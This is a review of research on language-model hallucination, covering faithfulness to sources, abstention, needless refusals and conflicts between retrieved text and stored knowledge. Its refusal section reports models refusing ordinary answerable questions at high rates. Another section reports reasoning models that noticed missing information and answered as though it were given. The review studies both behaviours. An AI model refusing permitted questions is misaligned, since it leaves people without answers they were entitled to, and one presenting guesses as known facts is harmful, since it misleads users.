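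When measured with an automatic classifier, the rate fell from 46.5% to 4.3%, a far more favorable result. Dziri and colleagues had trained that classifier with FaithDial's rewritten replies as good examples and the original hallucinated replies as bad ones. It may therefore have rewarded the style of the rewritten replies as well as their faithfulness.

The human ratings also suggest that bad training data was only part of the problem. Of the rewritten replies, 5.6% were unfaithful, but the model trained on them hallucinated in 23.2% of its own replies. The best variant, which also learned to tell faithful replies from deliberately corrupted ones, hallucinated in 19.9%.

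The benefit of training on FaithDial carried over to other kinds of conversation. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the corresponding rates were 48.4% and 68.4%. Cooperativeness fell slightly in both cases.

### A newer test of both factors

The models in these experiments are tiny and old by current standards, but a similar problem appeared in ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that specializes in climate questions. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) split its answers into separate claims and had GPT-4o check each one against the retrieved passages. The passages supported only 30% of the claims, even though the model's training had included examples with sources attached.

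Those examples were the cause, because training on them in effect taught the model to go beyond its source. Many came from annotators who had written an answer and listed the web pages behind it. Software then picked the chunk of those pages that seemed most relevant, which often covered only part of the answer. In the largest group of such examples, the attached passages supported just 43% of the claims.

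Thulke and colleagues retrained the model without its examples of this type, about 4% of the total, and the share of supported claims rose to 57%. They also checked claims against the whole document collection, as a rough measure of truth:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original ClimateGPT | 59% | 61% |
| Retrained ClimateGPT | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion parameters) | 59% | 72% |

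The original model gained almost nothing from retrieval, while the retrained one gained 12 points from the same search system. This connects the two older experiments, because good passages make answers more accurate only if the model uses them, and a small amount of badly matched training data can teach it to ignore them.

Thulke and colleagues did not systematically validate these automatic scores against human judgments. Faithfulness also improved on a second automatic measure, with wholly faithful answers rising from 6% to 34%.

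### Training on facts the model does not know

Training data can also cause errors even when every answer in it is true. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on example questions and answers. Some of those answers contain facts the base model never learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 which found that models learn such facts slowly and may then make more errors about facts they already knew.

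Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this effect in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They questioned each model repeatedly to sort facts into those it always got right and those it never did. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had always got right. In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

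A model that learns new facts might become less accurate on old ones because it learns to answer whether or not it knows, because it runs out of room for facts, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching a model made-up places and their countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the city-like names but by at most 4 with the codes. Interference fits this result best, since a habit of guessing or a shortage of room should have done similar damage in both cases.

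Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Learning one new fact changes the score of a possible answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, which measures the similarity of two vectors. The vectors k_new and k_old represent the new and old subjects. The vector u_y represents the answer y, u_a the new fact's answer, and ū the average of the answers the model currently predicts. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The middle term is positive for y = Greece, and the last term is large because the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan. The score of "Greece" for Milan therefore rises, and if it exceeds the score of "Italy", the model has forgotten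 that Milan is in Italy. A random code resembles no city, so the last term is small and the model retains the fact about Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues also reduced this drop by saving a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalizing later versions for departing from the copy's predictions. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a standard set of instruction examples, the drop from the peak was 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with the penalty.

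Other studies find the same damage but only partial remedies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damages its knowledge of people it learned about earlier, and that mixing old data back in only partly helps. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced hallucination.

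### Learning to guess

Kaplan and colleagues define "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Their experiments therefore can't rule out a separate effect, where training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to guess about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B in *Stick to What You Know*.

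The researchers broke 3,468 training answers into claims and asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two replies per question. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting reply and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

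When Qwen was trained on the original answers, an automatic checker found support for 36.0% of the claims in its biographies. Training on the rewritten answers raised this to 56.2%, but the model also declined to write about 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Much of the improvement came from skipping people it would otherwise have described inaccurately.

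The rewritten data contained refusals, which could have taught the model to refuse regardless of the other answers. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which every training set had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and only the share of known claims in the other answers varied:

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Supported claims in the rest |
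|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar claims leads a model to guess. Answers in which half the claims were unfamiliar did almost as much harm as answers in which all of them were, so a developer who removes only some of the unfamiliar claims may gain little. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the training answers also differed somewhat in length.

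It is less clear how much this matters for finished assistants. The official Qwen 3 Instruct, which had much more training of other kinds, refused to write 243 of the biographies, and the checker marked 60.5% of the claims in the rest as supported. Later stages of training can evidently produce similar caution. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, whose training data is not public.

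Restricting training to known facts could also cause problems for systems that use retrieval. If a training example includes a source but the model already knows the answer, the model can answer correctly without reading the source. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier experiments found that training on many such examples makes a model rely more on stored knowledge and ignore the supplied text. Examples in which the text contradicts what the model knows have the opposite effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples requiring the use of a supplied text were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. Becker and colleagues tested their models without retrieval, so it is unknown whether the data that made the models more cautious would also make them worse at using a source.

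## Answering when the supplied knowledge is not enough

Even a model that keeps to its source will receive questions that the source doesn't answer. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether headphones can be returned without their box, but the returns page gives only deadlines. The safe reply is that the page doesn't cover this. To measure how often models abstain in such cases, researchers must first determine which questions the supplied text can answer.

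### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test that needs only the question and the supplied text, or context. The context is sufficient exactly when the information in it makes at least one answer a plausible reply to the question.

An answer A′ is "plausible" if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The context must also settle the question, so it is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

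In one of their examples, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. The reader has to supply the fact about trains, so the standard is looser than strict entailment.

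In another example, the question is where Bob was born. The context includes the fact that his mother was born in New York, which doesn't establish his own birthplace. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Both of the original contexts are relevant, and a retriever could easily rank them highly, so relevance is weaker than sufficiency. Entailment, the "according to" test, checks whether the source supports a particular answer, whereas sufficiency only requires that the source support some answer. A developer can therefore check sufficiency before the model replies and without knowing the right answer.

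A source can also be sufficient but wrong. The shop's outdated returns page passes a sufficiency check because it gives a definite deadline. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a stricter standard. In one of its conditions, a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one in a passage, and only abstention counts as correct. A sufficiency check would not help there, because the altered passage still answers the question.

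To test whether a judge model could apply their definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set difficult by including text that was closely related to the question but not sufficient to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the labels (107 of 115) when given one worked example and 87.0% without it. Searching the context for the known answer did fairly well for a crude method, matching 80.9%, but it requires knowing the answer.

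### Five models with and without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the hand-labelled questions, and sorted the replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers (which they call hallucinations). The context was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
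|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the context was insufficient, all five models abstained on at least half of the questions, but they also gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors increased most, from two with sufficient context to 19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate also rose a lot. For the other three models, the rise is small enough to be chance in samples of this size. Even with sufficient context, four of the five models gave wrong answers to more than a tenth of the questions, so better retrieval would not have removed all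 the errors.

Retrieval can also make a model abstain less. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieved passages and on only 18.6% with them. Much of that drop may be appropriate, since the passages often contain the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident, whether or not the context helps.

### Correct answers from insufficient context

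The researchers repeated the experiment on three larger question sets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the context was sufficient. FreshQA (452 questions) asks about facts that change over time and comes with web pages chosen by hand. Musique and HotpotQA (500 questions each) often require the model to combine several facts. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for fewer than half of those in the other two sets.

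The models did surprisingly well when the context was insufficient:

| Correct with insufficient context | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues give a range of 35–62% for leading models, which is close to the first three rows. They believe stored knowledge explains most of it. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, for example on whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, or on which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the context and stored knowledge each supply part of the answer. One question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context includes the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but not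 that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which a model can infer. A few cases are labelling errors.

A chatbot that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose all the correct answers it can give in those cases. On Musique, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions, and GPT-4o still answered 61.4% of those correctly. Refusing them all would lose about 34 correct answers per 100 questions and prevent at most 21 wrong ones.

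The balance would be different for private documents. Without sufficient context, the models were right only 8–23% of the time on the hand-labelled questions, which the researchers describe as context-dependent. Stored knowledge is likely to help even less with questions about a document such as a tenant's lease.

### Selective answering

As an alternative to blanket refusal, Joren and colleagues estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and withhold the riskiest ones. Their estimate combines two signals. The first is the model's own confidence, c. For models with downloadable weights, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. This was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The second signal, s, is 1 if a judge model labels the context sufficient and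 0 if not. They used a smaller judge here, which reads the context in chunks and labels it sufficient if any single chunk is. This takes little compute, but it may miss answers that depend on facts in separate chunks.

A logistic regression turns the two signals into a probability of error:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)))

The researchers fitted the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ to questions with known answers. The system then abstains whenever P(wrong) exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, but usually raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. For example, a system that answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right has a coverage of 70% and a selective accuracy of 80%.

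Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions at about 70% coverage. The label brought no gain for Gemma on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence already predicted most of the errors, and the regression gave the label no weight.

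With this method, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model, and might set a strict one for medical questions. Training a model to abstain proved harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On test questions, the model then abstained less often (2.2%, down from 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers (74.8%, up from 59.4%).

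### Invented items and obscure ones

When a model is given no source, whether it should abstain depends on what it has stored. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, in an experiment separate from their main benchmark of long conversations. For art and research papers, they applied the same question templates to invented items and to real but obscure ones. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations. One art question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work by Aisha K. Belmonte, so it has no answer.

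Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that nothing prompts an answer about an invented item because it has left no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure item has left some trace and a guess could be right.

There is decent evidence that models have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in models' internal activity that track this recognition. Adjusting activity along these directions could make a model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent details about unknown ones.

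Other results fit the explanation less well. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), four models often answered questions about made-up subjects, such as which constellation contains the star "Bolo-03459", even though they had no stored information about them. The type of relation in the question predicted these errors. For some relations, a single simple formula approximately converts the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer, and it gives a result even for a subject that doesn't exist. The better such a formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer (correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84).

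The signal may also fail to distinguish the two groups, or it may not affect the reply. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that, in a family of Polish models, a measure of familiarity gave similar scores to obscure real entities and invented ones. The models also wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, even though their internal activity clearly marked the names as unfamiliar.

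Models also differ a lot in how often they answer when they lack the knowledge. On one test in *HalluLens* (2025), two Mistral models treated invented names as real more than 76% of the time. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models mostly refused when asked about little-known people, but some always produced a confident biography.

Traces in the training data therefore probably explain part of the finding, along with the type of question and how developers trained the model to respond to unfamiliar names. Fan and colleagues did not measure the traces directly, and their invented titles may have differed from real ones in style. People presumably ask about obscure real things far more often than about invented ones, so a benchmark made only of invented names could make a model look more cautious than it is in use.

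### AbstentionBench

Missing facts are only one reason to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others concern events after the model's training or omit information needed to answer them. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

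Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including a request for a missing detail or a statement that the question's premise is false. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small judge model scored the replies, and its scores were right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models are not reliable.

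Results for the 20 models varied by dataset, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Model size made almost no difference; Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. An instruction describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless refusals.

### Does training to reason make models refuse less?

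Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did so less even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and it got worse at this on one set of mathematics problems.

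The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt about whether they had enough information, but their final answers supplied the missing information as though it were given. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores detection and abstention separately, which distinguishes a model that failed to detect the missing information from one that detected the problem and answered anyway.

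The most likely cause is the reward used in reinforcement finetuning, which gives a model problems with known solutions and rewards correct final answers. If every problem has a solution, "I don't know" is never rewarded. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small models. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

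They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. In one such problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but not where the list starts. After the ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the new mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to 7 points, depending on the test. One small mathematics model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

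Refusals of unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. It may have, but the only answerable questions they tested were mathematical, so we can't tell whether the model also began refusing factual questions it could have answered.

Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. In Fan and colleagues' short-question experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained much more when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Together, these results suggest that the harm comes from what developers reward, and that they can avoid it.

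### The cost of needless refusals

A model that refuses everything will never invent an answer, so a score for abstention means little without a score for needless refusals. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, measured both. They wrote 54 questions about fictional companies and people, which a model can answer only from the supplied documents. For the unanswerable versions they removed the documents that contained the answer and left the related ones in place, and they added six questions with contradictory or broken-up text. All the models had instructions to abstain if the evidence was missing. These are some of the results in English:

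| Model | Handled unanswerable questions correctly | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |

The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4, also refused 20 of the 54 questions it should have answered, though it refused only eight in Japanese. Caution doesn't always reduce usefulness by the same amount. Llama 3.1 8B and o3 did equally well on the unanswerable questions, but Llama refused three times as many answerable ones. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models fall back on refusal when they can't work out the answer. With so few questions, one reply changes these rates by about 2 percentage points.

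How much needless refusals matter depends on how often the documents contain the answer. Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 questions and its search finds the answer to 900 of them. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 would refuse about 333 of the 900, and GPT-5 about 84. On the other 100 questions, Claude would give about three wrong answers and GPT-5 about seven. Overall, Claude would make roughly four fewer errors than GPT-5 but needlessly refuse 249 more questions. If the search found the answer only half the time, Claude would make about 17 fewer errors and needlessly refuse 139 more questions. Few companies would accept either trade for questions about returns, but a hospital might for questions about doses.

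This comparison leaves out wrong answers to the answerable questions and treats every refusal as final. A refusal does much less harm if the assistant can pass the question to a person or search again. Joren and colleagues note that a system could keep retrieving text until their sufficiency judge rates the text sufficient.

According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar will refuse more often on little-known subjects. People asking about a small town or a minor illness would get fewer answers, even when the model could have answered correctly.

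### The newest models

Most of these studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do better when a document lacks the requested fact. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) tested models by requesting a figure that did not appear in a very long document. Claude Fable 5 avoided inventing evidence 100% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test is of limited use for choosing an assistant, because a model that always replied "not found" would presumably score 100%.

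The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models answer without a source. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusals count as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

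The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. A model that knows little can do very well on this measure by declining nearly every question. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the best rate (1%).

The leading models differ mainly in how they handle what they don't know. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate in the newer version, with 68% of answers correct, but its net score of 46 implies that another 22% were wrong. It gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it failed to get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that about 59% of its answers were correct and 5% were wrong. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give a user about nine more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon,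 but also about 17 more wrong ones.

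## Conflicts between supplied text and stored knowledge

When a source contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model can fail in two ways. It may ignore a correct source and give a mistaken or outdated answer from memory, or it may repeat a false answer from the source even though its stored answer was correct.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The medical reference page they used gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without it. They then multiplied the dose on the page by various factors and asked again:

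| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg | No | No |
| 12 mg | 20 mg | No | No |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 45 mg | 45 mg | Yes | No |
| 300 mg | 20 mg | No | No |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the unaltered page. When the passage was changed to say 45 mg, the model repeated that figure, so its reply passes a faithfulness test but fails a factual one. When the passage said 300 mg, a tenfold overdose, GPT-4o rejected that figure but gave its own original wrong one, which fails both tests. Answering 300 mg would have been the most dangerous reply, but it would have passed the faithfulness test.

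### Swapping the answer in a passage

In most research on knowledge conflicts, researchers find questions that a model answers correctly, replace the answer in the supplied passage with a different one, and count how often the model gives each answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the replacement in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their passages reports that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

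Their main measure is the memorization ratio,

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. Suppose that a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The 30 other replies don't affect the ratio, although they are often wrong too. For example, one altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken) as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

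The models were versions of T5 that Longpre and colleagues had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. One model had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. This pattern suggests that the model was repeating answers it had memorized. However, Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, so in the last group it may have had no memorized answer to repeat for many of the questions.

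Larger models reverted to memorized answers more often. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models trained on poorly matched passages also relied more on memory, much as ClimateGPT learned to go beyond its sources.

Some of the failures may come from clumsy edits to the passages. Human graders picked the intended answer 82% of the time with the edited passages, compared with 91% with the originals.

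### Credulous and stubborn models

Later models mostly erred in the other direction. Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They first recorded each model's unaided answer, which let them examine both kinds of failure:

| Model | Passage wrong, model right: followed passage | Passage wrong, model right: kept own answer | Passage right, model wrong: followed passage | Passage right, model wrong: kept own answer |
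|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

In the remaining cases the model gave a third answer. Every model was far more likely to adopt a false answer from the passage than to keep a false answer of its own. The contrast with T5 probably reflects training. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 on many of the answers they later removed, whereas the 2024 models were general assistants instructed to use the passage.

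Following the passage is a sensible default if most passages are right, although it is difficult to recognize the ones that are wrong. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly on its own and 94.1% with a correct passage. For news questions, it answered 8.8% and 97.1% correctly. A model that knew as much as GPT-4o would therefore do better by copying every passage than by ignoring them all, as long as more than about 47% of the passages were correct.

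The further an altered answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Wu and colleagues altered numbers with ten multipliers from 0.1 to 10. For names, they asked for a slight, a significant and a comical change, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. In one case, the correct answer was the tennis player Sandy Gumulya. GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" from the altered passage, but when the passage had "Sandy Bubbleyumya" it gave the correct name, even though it had named a different player without any passage. Small errors are therefore more likely to reach the user, and they can still do harm, for example when a dose is 50% too high.

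The model also followed the passage less often when it was more confident in its unaided answer, which Wu and colleagues measured as the average probability it gave to that answer's tokens. The strength of this relationship varied by subject. At its strongest, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of following the passage.

One simple correction has the system answer each question with and without the passage. It ranks each answer's probability against those typical of answers produced the same way, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a mix of right and wrong passages. Errors from following a wrong passage fell by about two thirds, but errors from ignoring a right one quadrupled from a low level.

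Changing the prompt had similar effects. The model followed the passage less when asked to use its own judgment than when told to adhere strictly to the passage. Adding four related documents cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted a false answer from 58.2% to 38.3%, while the rate at which it adopted a correct one fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. For Claude Opus, the extra documents reduced the first rate by less and the second by more, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

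The experiment contained far more false passages than a normal search would return, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and some may be faulty. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which is impossible because it would require an average speed of over 700 km/h.

### When following a false passage counts as success

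*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) scores models by nearly the opposite rule. It has about 4,900 questions with passages, in three groups. In one group of about 1,000 questions, the passage contradicts common sense or known facts (the paper's title gives the example "the Moon is Made of Marshmallows"), and the model should answer from the passage anyway.

The other groups test whether a model notices a problem in the text. In about 2,400 questions, the passage lacks a necessary detail, and the right reply is "unknown". *Thomson* (2026) notes that such cases are relevant to legal work and gives an example. The question is whether there were more solo drivers or carpoolers in 2009, but the passage has 2009 figures only for solo drivers, and its carpooler figures are from 2015. In another 1,500 questions, the documents contradict each other, for instance about a character's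 name, and the model should report the conflict. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a testing suite that includes the benchmark, the expected answers are words such as "unknown" and "conflict", so part of the score depends on whether the model follows the answer format.

Ming and colleagues combined the three groups into one normalized score. Scores for the best model from each of seven organizations ranged from 30.3% to 76.8%. According to the summary in *HalluLens*, models had particular trouble with the passages that contradict known facts, where they often reverted to common knowledge.

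This seems to conflict with the finding that models readily accept false text, but the size of the alterations may explain it. A passage that contradicts common sense resembles the extreme edits in Wu and colleagues' ClashEval, which models tended to reject. ClashEval counts that rejection as a success, while Ming and colleagues' FaithEval counts it as a failure. A model that always followed its source would get full marks on this part of FaithEval and adopt every false answer in ClashEval. Neither score alone is enough for a developer to choose a model. The FaithEval score is more relevant for a contract assistant, and the ClashEval score is more relevant for a medical assistant that searches the open web.

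Both benchmarks use passages that someone altered or selected to create a problem, but real search results often disagree for less clear-cut reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for each of a set of questions likely to produce disagreement. People then labeled what kind of conflict, if any, the results contained. Two pages may express opposing opinions, for example, or give different but compatible parts of an answer. Choosing one page over the other would be a mistake in either case, so a model's success at spotting a swapped name tells us little about how it would handle these conflicts.

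### Passages that are on topic but do not help

A passage can also cause errors without contradicting the model's stored knowledge. Shuster and colleagues' best chatbot made more errors with 25 passages than with five. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested which kinds of passage cause errors. They call a passage "distracting" if it is close in meaning to the question but doesn't help answer it, and so is not sufficient context. They call it "random" if it was retrieved for a different question.

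They gave Gemma 3 27B one passage at a time with trivia questions that it could answer correctly without any. They tested both the base model and the finished assistant (the "instruction-tuned" version):

| Version | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
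| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

In more than 90% of cases with an unhelpful passage, the assistant version failed to give an answer it had stored. With random passages it nearly always abstained. Abstaining is correct for a tool that must answer only from its documents, but a nuisance in a general assistant. Distracting passages were worse because they also led to wrong answers in 29.7% of cases. Other models gave more of their stored answers. With distracting passages, Llama 4 still answered 34.7% of its easy trivia questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next answered 48.8%.

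Distracting passages do less harm when a relevant passage accompanies them. When Yeh and Li mixed one relevant passage with three distracting ones, Gemma's accuracy on the easy questions was 82.6%, and with all 20 retrieved passages it was 90.3%. They suggest that some systems may not need to filter passages aggressively. That advice looks riskier for questions the model can't answer alone, where Llama 4's accuracy was 62.8% with only a relevant passage and 43.8% with all 20.

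### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a current language model has two main parts, attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens, including the source text, to the position where the model is writing. The feed-forward network then transforms the information at that position, and earlier research found that these networks store much of the model's knowledge. Both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, from which the model predicts the next token. A natural hypothesis is that unfaithful answers occur when the feed-forward networks add too much and the attention heads too little.

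Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, using replies that people had labelled as hallucinated if they contradicted the retrieved text or lacked its support. They defined two scores for each token the model writes. The external context score of an attention head is

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

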